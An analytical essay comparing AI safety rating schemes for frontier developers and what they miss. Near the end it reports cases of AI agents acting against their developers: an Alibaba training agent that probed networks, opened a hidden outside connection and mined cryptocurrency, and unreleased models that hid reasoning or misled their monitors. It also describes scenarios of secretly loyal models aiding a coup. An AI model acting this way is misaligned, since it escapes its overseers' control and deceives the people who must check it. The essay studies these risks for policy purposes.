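Two separate marks would avoid most of this. One, for control, would depend on how serious the behaviour was and whether it happened again after the company said it had fixed the cause. The hospital case would count against OpenAI here, and more heavily because an automated grader had marked some of the model's answers correct. Training can reinforce behaviour that a grader rewards, so the fault lay partly in how OpenAI ran the exercise.

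The other mark, for detection and disclosure, would depend on who found the problem first and how long the company took to notice and publish it. OpenAI would get a mixed result. It has published far more detail than the public usually gets, but it did not notice three of the four cases it added in October until August or September. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in only when Hugging Face told it weeks later. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also been slow, disclosing similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

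Raters could also estimate what share of its incidents a company publishes. If outsiders independently discovered ten incidents and the company had already published four of them, it is probably publishing about 40% of such incidents. The estimate would be rough, because outsiders mostly see what agents do on public websites and would rarely find incidents inside a company. But a company could no longer expect full marks just because it had published no incidents.

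The Index already puts a company's record of incidents and its reporting of them under separate indicators, in different domains. OpenAI published the 19 cases after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so none of them affected the company's July grades.

### Do ratings change what companies do?

Raters hope that companies will behave better if the public can compare them. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, says this is happening. He told Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, that the industry had begun to take the Index more seriously, since four of the five American companies, all but Meta, now answered its survey. He cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of improvement.

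The next edition gives this mixed support. Meta answered the survey for the first time, but xAI, which had taken part since the first edition, stopped, so the total was still four of the five American companies. Answering the survey is also one of the Index's 37 indicators, so a company earns credit for taking part whether or not it becomes any safer. Google has still not published its full whistleblowing policy, so its openness may have helped the institute more than its own staff.

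Companies can also write their frameworks to score well. Because SaferAI scores only text, a company with the median score of 18% could in principle copy its rivals' best provisions into its framework and reach 51% without running one more test. California's fines for violating a framework make this riskier than it used to be. Ratings and the law therefore work better together than either would alone, since ratings reward firm commitments and the law punishes companies that break them.

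Experience with an older AI rating is not very encouraging. Researchers have scored AI companies' openness since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall may come from changes in which companies or questions the index covered. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, and the researchers take this as a sign that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little benefit in a high one. If so, ratings may lift the worst performers more than they push the leaders. AI21 Labs did improve from 25 to 66 in two years.

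Ratings may also influence companies indirectly, by giving campaigners information. Wang and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis of a long-running index of how well technology companies respect their users' rights. The analyst interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had given social movements useful and newsworthy information. Any changes that campaigners bring about this way might take years to appear in a company's score.

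It is hard to separate these effects from those of new laws, and no study appears to have done so for AI safety ratings. Several facts suggest that law explains more of the recent growth in published frameworks:

- xAI (2025) updated its framework on December 30, 2025, two days before California's law took effect, and wrote in it that the document complies with that law. Anthropic published its separate compliance framework the same month.
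- The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks of five companies to approaching American and European deadlines.
- xAI stopped answering the voluntary survey in 2026 but continued to update its framework.
- DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai received poor grades in 2025 and still had no framework in July 2026.

The last point is weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies are subject to different rules and may care less about an American nonprofit's opinion. But the leading American companies have also moved away from what raters want where the law gives them a choice. Four of them weakened their promises to pause, and none has set a numerical risk tolerance. The clearest effect of the ratings themselves is on survey responses, which no law requires.

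To test whether its criteria measure safety or paperwork, a rater could compare how much scores improve on criteria the law covers and on those it does not. It could also keep a few criteria secret until after grading. If companies improved only on the published ones, they would probably be tailoring their documents to the rubric.

Even the law requires developers to disclose only some of the evidence. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered OpenAI's incidents, and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

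### Audits with access to private information

An auditor with access to the companies' internal records could tell the careful, secretive developer from its careless rival. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of such audits. Independent private organisations would check a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper's many authors include two SaferAI researchers and a member of the Index's panel, although not every author endorses every part of it.

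The auditors would examine the whole company, including models that only its staff use. They might see a model's internal workings, training methods, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. They could also interview staff. To protect secrets, a few of them could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a summary.

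Not every audit would justify the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the audit offers | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly concerns particular systems | Now, as a baseline for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader view of its risks | Soon, for the leading developers |
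| 3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a fuller check of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The difference between levels matters in practice, because an auditor who relied on OpenAI's own account would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI did. An auditor with direct access to the agents' logs might have found it, but only by searching an enormous number of them. Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring between the periodic reviews, partly because AI systems change so often that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They think findings should lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

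Audits would cost companies money, take up staff time, and possibly delay releases. They would also create a security risk, because every outsider with access to a company's secrets is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Companies already accept similar risks with financial auditors and the specialists they hire to attack their networks, which suggests they could manage this one.

A harder problem is that an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company it audits chooses and pays it. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and other ways of paying auditors. They also want a body that oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies.

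There are also too few qualified auditors, and companies have weak incentives to be audited. The proposal would strengthen those incentives through insurance and government contracts, for example by requiring audits of systems that public agencies buy for health care or defence. Demand could then grow faster than the supply of competent auditors, and the audits might become the box-ticking they were supposed to replace. Starting with the few leading developers would reduce this risk.

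Raters could publish the level of assurance beside each score without waiting for the highest levels. Readers could then distinguish a score of 75% based on a company's own account from one that an auditor has checked. SaferAI already gives marks for outside verification on some criteria. If raters extended this to most criteria, a careful company that preferred to say little in public could earn a good score by opening its records to an auditor.

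## How scores are combined, and why raters rank companies differently

Most readers see only a company's overall score, which combines dozens of judgments. The table gives the overall results of the three working schemes. The Future of Life Institute uses American letter grades, where an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 points and a minus subtracts 0.3.

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
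|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 3% | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Z.ai | Not assessed | Not assessed | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | Not assessed | Not assessed | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
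| DeepSeek | Not assessed | 1% | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | F (0.33) |

Stelling and colleagues produced the SaferAI scores. They also gave G42 24%, Amazon 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. They finished the scoring before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and SaferAI has since updated the ratings on its website.

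All three schemes cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and they rank these five companies similarly, with Anthropic first and xAI last. Of the ten possible pairs of these companies, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about which company is better in two, and the July 2026 Index disagrees with each of them in one. Some of this agreement arises because the Index borrows evidence from both of the other schemes.

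Raters' scores are much harder to compare than their rankings. The scales have different maximums and standards, so Anthropic's 34% is not necessarily a worse result than its C+. The Index scores also do not certify how safely any particular model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out to companies that buy AI products.

### Three sources of disagreement

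Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies, including MSCI, Moody's and S&P Global. It sorted their methods into a common list of categories, then calculated how much of the disagreement came from scope, measurement and weight. *ESG Measurement and Impact* (Berg, 2022) defines scope as which attributes a rater includes, measurement as how it measures them, and weight as how it adds them up.

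AI safety ratings differ in scope, measurement and weight. AI Lab Watch scores a company's published safety research, and SaferAI does not. Both score testing for dangerous capabilities, but SaferAI measures what a company promises to test, while AI Lab Watch measures what it has tested. AI Lab Watch also gave scheming far more weight in its total than SaferAI gives the nearest equivalent.

Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement between ESG ratings to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. Three schemes with five companies in common provide far too little data to repeat that calculation for AI developers. But the published scores are detailed enough to work out by hand why the raters disagree about particular companies.

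### How Meta came out ahead of Google DeepMind

SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch puts Meta 16 points below, and the July 2026 Index puts it more than half a letter grade below.

Weights cannot explain this difference in ranking, because Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories and all six of the Index's domains. No change to the weights in either scheme could put Meta ahead. The raters must have looked at different things or measured them differently.

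Nearly half of the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta on AI Lab Watch, about 7.6 points, comes from risk assessment, where Google DeepMind scored 29% for its tests and Meta scored 1%. Another 3.9 points come from safety research. SaferAI reads only the companies' frameworks, so it would not count their test results or papers. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta's framework was more explicit in committing to model how a catastrophe might happen, and more detailed in committing to monitor its models after release. Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

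The Index provides a partial check on this explanation, because its Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's indicators. Google DeepMind got a C there and Meta a C-, the smallest gap between them in any domain. In Information Sharing, the gap was more than a full letter. The two companies' ratings differ much more when a rater looks at their record than when it reads their policies.

Before SaferAI narrowed its scope, it also rated Google DeepMind above Meta. TIME reported in October 2024 that SaferAI had rated Google DeepMind's risk management "weak" and Meta's "very weak", though the comparison is imperfect because Meta had not yet published a framework. Raters that focus on policy documents don't always favour Meta, because the result depends on which policies they read and what they look for in them. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge,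 once scored companies' published safety policies and gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%, even though Google DeepMind lost marks for not yet having a policy on scaling up its models.

A modest change in weights would also erase Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings. Each of the four dimensions counts for 25% of the total, and Google DeepMind scores higher only on risk treatment, with 27% to Meta's 20%. It would overtake Meta if risk treatment counted for more than about 34% and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. A reader who cares most about actual protections might well prefer those weights.

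Changes in grading could have the same effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a July sheet that applied an earlier version of SaferAI's criteria, gave Meta 33% for risk identification, and the institute's matching sheet gave it 36% for risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues later gave it 23% and 27%, although they do not list Meta among the companies that revised their frameworks during the analysis. Together, the two drops are equivalent to almost 5 points of Meta's overall score, several times its lead over Google DeepMind.

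Google DeepMind's score also changed, from 16% in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) to 11% in the later paper, but in this case the company had weakened its text.

Stelling and colleagues say that the schemes complement one another because they measure different things. This is true for Meta and Google DeepMind as long as readers treat SaferAI's ranking as a comparison of written commitments, not as evidence that Meta manages catastrophic risk better than Google DeepMind.

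### What an average can hide

The Index gives its six domains equal weight. If Anthropic's July 2026 grade for Existential Safety had been an F instead of a D+, its total would have fallen from 2.66 to no lower than 2.38, which is still a C+ and still ahead of OpenAI's 2.28. This is because a D+ covers averages from 1.3 to just under 1.7, so Anthropic could lose at most 1.7 points in that domain, or 0.28 overall. A company could therefore have no credible strategy for controlling its future models and still receive the highest grade in the industry.

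Averaging makes sense when strength in one area can offset weakness in another. That is sometimes true here, because sharing information lets outsiders find a company's mistakes. But openness can't make up for a model that nobody can stop. Giving each company its lowest domain grade instead would leave Anthropic and OpenAI with a D+, Google DeepMind with a D and the other six companies with an F, so the ratings would no longer distinguish Meta from Mistral. The simplest solution is to publish the lowest grade next to the average.

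Equal weights also reflect a view about what the rating is for. Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety are the domains closest to catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but they make up only half of the total. If only those three counted, and each letter grade had its face value, xAI would average 0.57 and rise from seventh place to fifth, while Z.ai and Alibaba would average 0.23 each. Much of xAI's low overall grade comes from failures in Governance and in Current Harms, where the reviewers cited reports that its chatbot had produced sexual images of children. Those failures are serious, but a reader concerned only with catastrophic risk would rank xAI differently.

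AI Lab Watch's table shows that choosing different categories can change which company leads. Anthropic led Google DeepMind overall, 27% to 21%. Its advantage in risk assessment, safety research and sharing information was worth about 7.5 points, more than its overall lead. The companies were much closer on the two categories that deal most directly with preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

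| | Scheming | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3% | 12% |
| Google DeepMind | 8% | 4% |

If only these two categories counted, and *w* were the share of the weight given to scheming, Anthropic would score (12 − 9*w*)% and Google DeepMind (4 + 4*w*)%. Anthropic would lead if *w* were below 8/13, or about 62%, and Google DeepMind would lead if it were higher. The scorecard gives scheming a weight of 21 and misuse 12, so *w* is 64% and Google DeepMind would lead, 6.5% to 6.3%.

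That lead means very little, because the site publishes whole percentages and rounding could easily reverse it. Both companies scored under 7%, which is more important. Anthropic led the scorecard mainly because it tested, studied and disclosed more, not because it was clearly better prepared to prevent a catastrophe.

### Was AI Lab Watch too focused on rogue AI?

When Zach Stein-Perlman launched the original scorecard in 2024, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, complained that it concentrated on AI systems that turn against people and paid too little attention to biological weapons. He thought Stein-Perlman should state that focus openly instead of presenting the site as a general tracker of extreme risks. He also thought the scorecard handled rogue AI badly. Many people who worry about that risk expect a model to escape during training, so he would have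 given about half the priority to precautions at that stage.

Hendrycks also accused the scorecard of counting the same thing several times. A company earned points for having someone work on scalable oversight, which means supervising models whose work people cannot easily check. He thought two other sections rewarded much the same research. Such overlap gives a subject more weight than it appears to have from the published figures. The Index also has some overlap, since three of its four Governance indicators concern whistleblowing, although its graders are free to discount them.

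He concluded that the scorecard was too idiosyncratic to put social pressure on companies. Stein-Perlman disagreed on some facts but did not deny its focus, and offered a longer reply if readers wanted one. In a discussion of his launch announcement, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, he wrote that a version designed for public attention would have more widely acceptable criteria, less focus on existential risk, recognised experts as scorers and the backing of a credible organisation. He expected somebody else to produce one soon. The first AI Safety Index, which closely fits this description, appeared later that year.

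Stein-Perlman kept the emphasis on rogue AI in the 2025 scorecard but stated his worries on its front page, so readers could at least see where the weights came from. The weights also made little difference. Swapping them, so that misuse counted for 21% and scheming for 12%, would have changed each company's overall score by less than one point, because every company scored so poorly on both. This is consistent with Berg and colleagues' finding that weights were the least important source of disagreement among ESG ratings.

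Hendrycks's complaint would matter more if companies improved in one area but not the other. A rater could then let readers set their own weights. Someone suggested this at the launch, and Stein-Perlman promised a simple spreadsheet. The Leverhulme Centre had already published its scores in a form readers could change.

Measurement was a bigger problem for AI Lab Watch. In 2024, for example, a commenter said that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it. So he published a security score that he suspected was unfair to Google, and changing the weights would not have corrected it.

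### What a score of 50% means

In the discussion under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman's announcement of the 2025 scorecard, one reader called percentages based on guesswork silly and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Another asked why the site had so many numbers if its author did not feel great about them. Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were "much better than nothing" and conveyed real information that a more cautious design would lose. One of the site's designers added that they helped readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. AI Lab Watch itself says that its author endorses "the words more than the numbers".

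This is a good reason to use the numbers as a guide to the text, but it does not answer the reader's question. SaferAI comes closer by defining its scores in words, so that 50% means moderate treatment with important gaps. But these definitions apply only to single criteria. A company that scored 50% on every criterion could have the same total as one that scored 100% on half of them and zero on the rest, even though the second company might have no security at all.

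Percentages also make equal differences look equally important. Nobody has shown that a company cuts its risk as much by raising its score from 10% to 25% as by raising it from 75% to 90%. Anthropic's overall score of 34% does not mean that it is 34% safe or has removed 34% of the danger.

A company's score is easier to interpret when compared with the 51% that a framework combining every company's best provisions would score. Anthropic's 34% is about two-thirds of that. A rater could publish this fraction beside each score.

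### Expert judgment or published reasons

Berg (2025), in a summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because investors can't check them against a single outcome, as they can check a credit rating against whether the borrower repaid its debts. Ratings of catastrophic risk have the same problem, so readers have to judge the reasoning behind them.

SaferAI has published more than 100,000 words explaining its ratings, so a reader who thinks it misread Google DeepMind's framework can find the passage, change the score and recalculate the total. Stelling and colleagues invite readers to do this where they disagree. Readers can't do this with the Index because the graders' individual marks and weights are not public.

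The Future of Life Institute has experts grade companies without fixed weights, so they can recognise when two small failures are dangerous in combination. Confidentiality probably also makes it easier for an academic to give an F to a company that funds research in their field. The institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts decide what matters and keeping them consistent with one another, and says that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

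Small differences in judgment can change a published grade. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C when its score dropped by 0.03 points, from just above the 2.3 boundary to just below it. If six experts graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a grade one full letter higher, the company would have kept its C+. The institute calls 2.28 a C+ in one place in its text but lists it as a C in its table.

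Discretion also leaves more room for what Berg and colleagues call a rater effect, in which a rater's overall opinion of a company influences its scores in particular categories. Anthropic led all six domains of the Index in December 2025 and five in July 2026. It may be better at most things, or graders who think of it as the careful company may interpret ambiguous evidence in its favor. SaferAI's researchers also know whose framework they are reading, but readers can at least compare the quotation with the score.

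For most purposes SaferAI's openness is more valuable, because it lets outsiders correct mistakes. The institute could get much of this benefit without naming anyone by publishing the highest and lowest grade in each domain and explaining roughly which indicators determined the result.

### Comparing companies across countries

In the July 2026 Index, the five American-owned companies averaged 1.78, the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74, and Mistral, the only company based in continental Europe, scored 0.33. The institute stresses that one company from each region failed and concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem. The failures support that conclusion, but a single company provides almost no evidence about Europe as a whole.

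The Chinese scores are hard to interpret because Chinese companies answer mainly to regulators, while American companies have relied more on public promises, so the institute gives its graders a summary of Chinese rules. National rules require companies to register algorithms, assess security before releasing a service, and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and suspension of the service. Technical standards are officially voluntary, but regulators use them to judge whether a company complies with the binding rules. Even drafts can influence companies that want to stay in regulators' favour.

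The institute says it is not obvious whether an American company is more likely to keep its own promise than a Chinese company is to follow a draft standard, and it leaves that judgment to the graders. This is fair, but two graders could reach different answers.

A Chinese company may also have given a regulator an assessment that outsiders never see, which could make its public record look worse than its practice. This is a weaker explanation for the F that all three companies received for Risk Assessment. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models, so the law does not clearly require the companies to test for catastrophic risks.

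The Index's results suggest that disclosure accounts for part of the gap. Z.ai and Alibaba got their best grades in Current Harms, where graders rely heavily on tests by outsiders. Each got a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. But that domain mostly concerns everyday harms, so their grades there do not show that the two companies are as well prepared for catastrophic ones.

Some indicators also suit Western companies better. Information Sharing includes whether a company reports to a process run by the G7, which China does not belong to, and whether it has signed the European Union's Code of Practice. A Chinese company can be open about its risks without doing either.

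Graders also have to decide whether a company deserves credit for doing what the law requires. In December 2025 the panel commended practices that Chinese rules make compulsory. In July 2026 the institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Legally required protections should count in a rating of how dangerous a company is, but not in a rating of how responsible its managers are. Graders should apply whichever rule they choose equally to American companies, since California now requires the largest developers to publish the frameworks for which they earn credit.

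The other schemes mostly avoid the problem, because SaferAI assesses no Chinese companies and AI Lab Watch covered only DeepSeek.

### Comparing one edition with the next

Anthropic's overall score on the Index was 2.67 in December 2025 and 2.66 in July 2026, even though its grade changed in every domain. Lower grades in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing offset higher grades in Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety and Governance.

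Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- even though the company weakened its promise to pause in the same period. Some graders may have given more weight to the new framework's outside reviews and greater detail. A reader who saw only the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

Changes in rank can mislead as well. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but in December only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth. xAI's score fell by 0.52 points, which is large enough to take seriously, though the company also stopped answering the survey, so graders had less evidence about it. Meta's score rose by 0.22 points, a smaller improvement than a two-place rise suggests.

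The Index's indicators barely changed between the two editions, so the editions are easier to compare than those of many indices. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models made larger changes to its transparency index in 2025. It added indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Raising the standard keeps an index useful as the technology changes, but a company that discloses exactly as much as before can get a lower score.

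Even if the indicators stay the same, the graders and their standards can change. The institute could measure this by asking each new panel to regrade a few companies using the previous edition's evidence. If the new grades were 0.2 points lower, a company whose score had fallen by 0.2 since that edition would probably not have got any worse.

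## What the criteria leave out

Even a consistent panel can grade only what its criteria cover. Raters designed the existing schemes mainly around catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but some serious dangers fall into neither category. Others fall into one of them but go unscored because outsiders cannot see them or because nobody rates the company responsible.

### Seizing power with obedient AI

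Anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and a coup can fail if they refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A very small group, or even one person, could then take over an established democracy. They describe three ways this might happen:

- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
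- The leaders of an AI company secretly train models to be loyal to them, and the models pass security tests and go into military service.
- A few insiders keep the best systems for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning to themselves, and use them to gain power.

The usual protections do little to stop a developer's own leaders from using AI to seize power. Filters and customer checks do not apply to a chief executive, and protections against loss of control do not address a model that helps its maker take power, because that model is still under its maker's control. Some protections could even make a coup easier. A model that reliably obeys whoever runs it is less likely to escape control but more useful to someone planning a coup. Limiting a dangerous model to a few trusted people keeps it from criminals but gives those people an advantage over everyone else.

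Raters barely cover the danger that insiders at an AI company could seize political power. The Future of Life Institute asks for a company's strategy to prevent this, but the strategy is one of many items that feed into a single grade. The institute also lists concentration of power among the harms that its Current Harms domain does not capture. SaferAI gives credit for evidence that a model will not act against its developer's intentions, but a developer is made up of many people, and a model secretly loyal to one of them would be acting as that person intended.

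A developer's rating is well suited to covering the risk of an AI-enabled coup by the company's own leaders, because the company holds the training records and usage logs. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most advanced systems with several parties. Each of these could be a criterion. Written promises should earn little credit, because a leader planning a coup would also lie in a survey, so an outside auditor would have to check whether the measures are in place. If a head of state is planning the coup, a developer's rating can cover only what the company agreed to supply and on what terms.

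### Losing influence without a rebellion

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Companies make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI systems do most of the work, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to care what people want.

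Much the same could happen to governments. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content, but that reason becomes much weaker if most of its revenue comes from taxes on AI profits. Each change would make the others harder to resist, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would also tend to lose business to less strict competitors.

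In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy, perhaps through government payments, but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

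*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might interrupt it by provoking a political backlash or shrinking the markets that pay for AI development. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth against such a backlash, and think the economy could increasingly serve AI systems instead of consumers. It is hard to know who is right, since no economy has ever functioned without human labour.

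A developer could get full marks for preventing misuse and loss of control and still speed up this process by selling a useful product that follows instructions. None of the rating schemes has a criterion for contributing to this process, even though David Krueger, one of the seven experts on the Index's panel, co-wrote the paper.

Developer ratings are mostly the wrong place to address AI replacing people in work and decision-making. The outcome depends on taxes, labour law and the choices of millions of businesses, and a rater who marked companies down for replacing workers would in effect be penalising them for making capable models. Lobbying is an exception, because companies do it themselves. The Index has an indicator for how companies engage with AI safety laws, and reviewers criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, reversing its position on Illinois legislation within a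 month, and having a connection to Leading the Future, a political fundraising group. A rater could extend this indicator to laws on taxation and work. Raters could also give companies credit for publishing data on which decisions their customers hand over to AI, which would help researchers measure how far AI has replaced people.

### Dangers nobody has listed

Most safety frameworks begin with a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company that tests only for these could miss a danger nobody has thought of. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies between 0% and 10% on SaferAI's criterion for finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 suggested that open-ended red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for discovering them. So a company could gain almost nothing on this criterion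 by copying its competitors.

The frameworks that the Index examined in July 2026 were only a little better. Anthropic relied on reading research, consulting experts, monitoring released models and investigating incidents, but specified no way to look for new kinds of risk before a release. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether other risks might arise. Meta went furthest, with expert workshops to identify new catastrophic outcomes. But according to the Index's evidence sheet, Meta holds these workshops when a model is likely to contribute substantially to a threat scenario, which seems to require that someone already has a scenario in mind.

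OpenAI and Meta also track a risk only if they can describe a plausible route from the model to the harm. This is a sensible way to choose priorities, but a new danger will usually fail the test at first because nobody has worked out the route yet.

At Alibaba, a general security alarm caught AI behaviour that no specific test had covered. According to the Index, an agent called ROME began probing internal networks during a routine training run, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency, all without being told to. The research team did not notice, but the company's firewall flagged a burst of security violations, which turned out to coincide with particular training episodes.

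A developer's rating should cover its search for unknown risks, because raters can judge the search without knowing what it will find. The European Union's Code of Practice already calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Raters could check how much time testers had for this, whether they could choose their own methods, and whether anything they found had ever changed the company's list of risks. The last check would be especially useful because Stelling and colleagues found that no company clearly committed to using red-teaming results in its risk models, so a discovery might never affect the company's plans.

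### Security that outsiders cannot see

The Future of Life Institute does not grade companies' spending on protecting model weights. It looks instead at how they assess their models' cybersecurity risks, which is a poor substitute because a company can measure its model's hacking ability carefully and still leave the weights easy to steal.

Spending would not be a very good measure of security either. A large cloud provider has more to protect than a start-up and will spend more even if its model weights are no safer. Known thefts provide some evidence. The Index records that hackers stole 450 of Mistral's repositories, containing source code and training data, although Mistral said that its core systems and user data were unaffected. But a company that never notices a theft will have a cleaner record than one that does. Security belongs in a developer's rating, but the useful evidence would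 be the results of an outsider's attempt to break in, which raters cannot get from public documents.

### Models the public never sees

The Index's Risk Assessment domain covers each company's current flagship model, but a company's strongest model may be available only to its staff. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August on a model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release it, but staff were using it "heavily" for coding, autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of the model's risks than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability.

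In November 2026, Axios published a more alarming account of unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources. Some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that keeping the systems under control was difficult or impossible in some tests. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot tell how severe the tests were. But neither company disputed the account in the replies the press reported. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

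Not releasing a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does much less to prevent loss of control, because an unreleased model can still sabotage research or break out of the company's computers. A hidden flaw might also spread to later models if the company trains them on data the unreleased model generated.

The Index has an indicator for how companies monitor internal models, but most of its evidence on dangerous capabilities is about released ones. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to internal use, saying the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before staff start using a model widely.

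The current approach also creates a bad incentive. If a company finds a new model too dangerous to release, it can keep using the model internally while graders assess an older, weaker one, and the company's grade may not fall.

A developer's rating should cover its unreleased models, and lack of evidence only partly excuses leaving them out. Anthropic's report on Model 2 shows that a company can discuss an internal model's risks without releasing the model. Raters could grade the most capable model in use anywhere in the company, and ask when staff first used it and which tests the company had finished by then. A company that refused to answer would lose marks for refusing, though the refusal would not show that it had a dangerous model.

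### Developers without a score

SaferAI's 2025 study rates only companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, all promised to publish one and did not, so they have no score. Cohere kept its promise and scored 8%. A reader who looked only at the table could think worse of Cohere than of the companies that published no framework.

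The Index avoids this problem by grading companies that have no framework, but it chooses companies mainly by how capable their released models are. A company that trained a very powerful model and kept it private would not qualify. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute made its selection, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of DeepSeek's continued investment. If DeepSeek dropped out of the Index, people could still download the models it has published.

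SaferAI's study, AI Lab Watch and the July 2026 Index all omit Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, although it is one of the companies that have disclosed incidents with their own agents. Readers cannot tell from these ratings whether an unrated company is careful or reckless.

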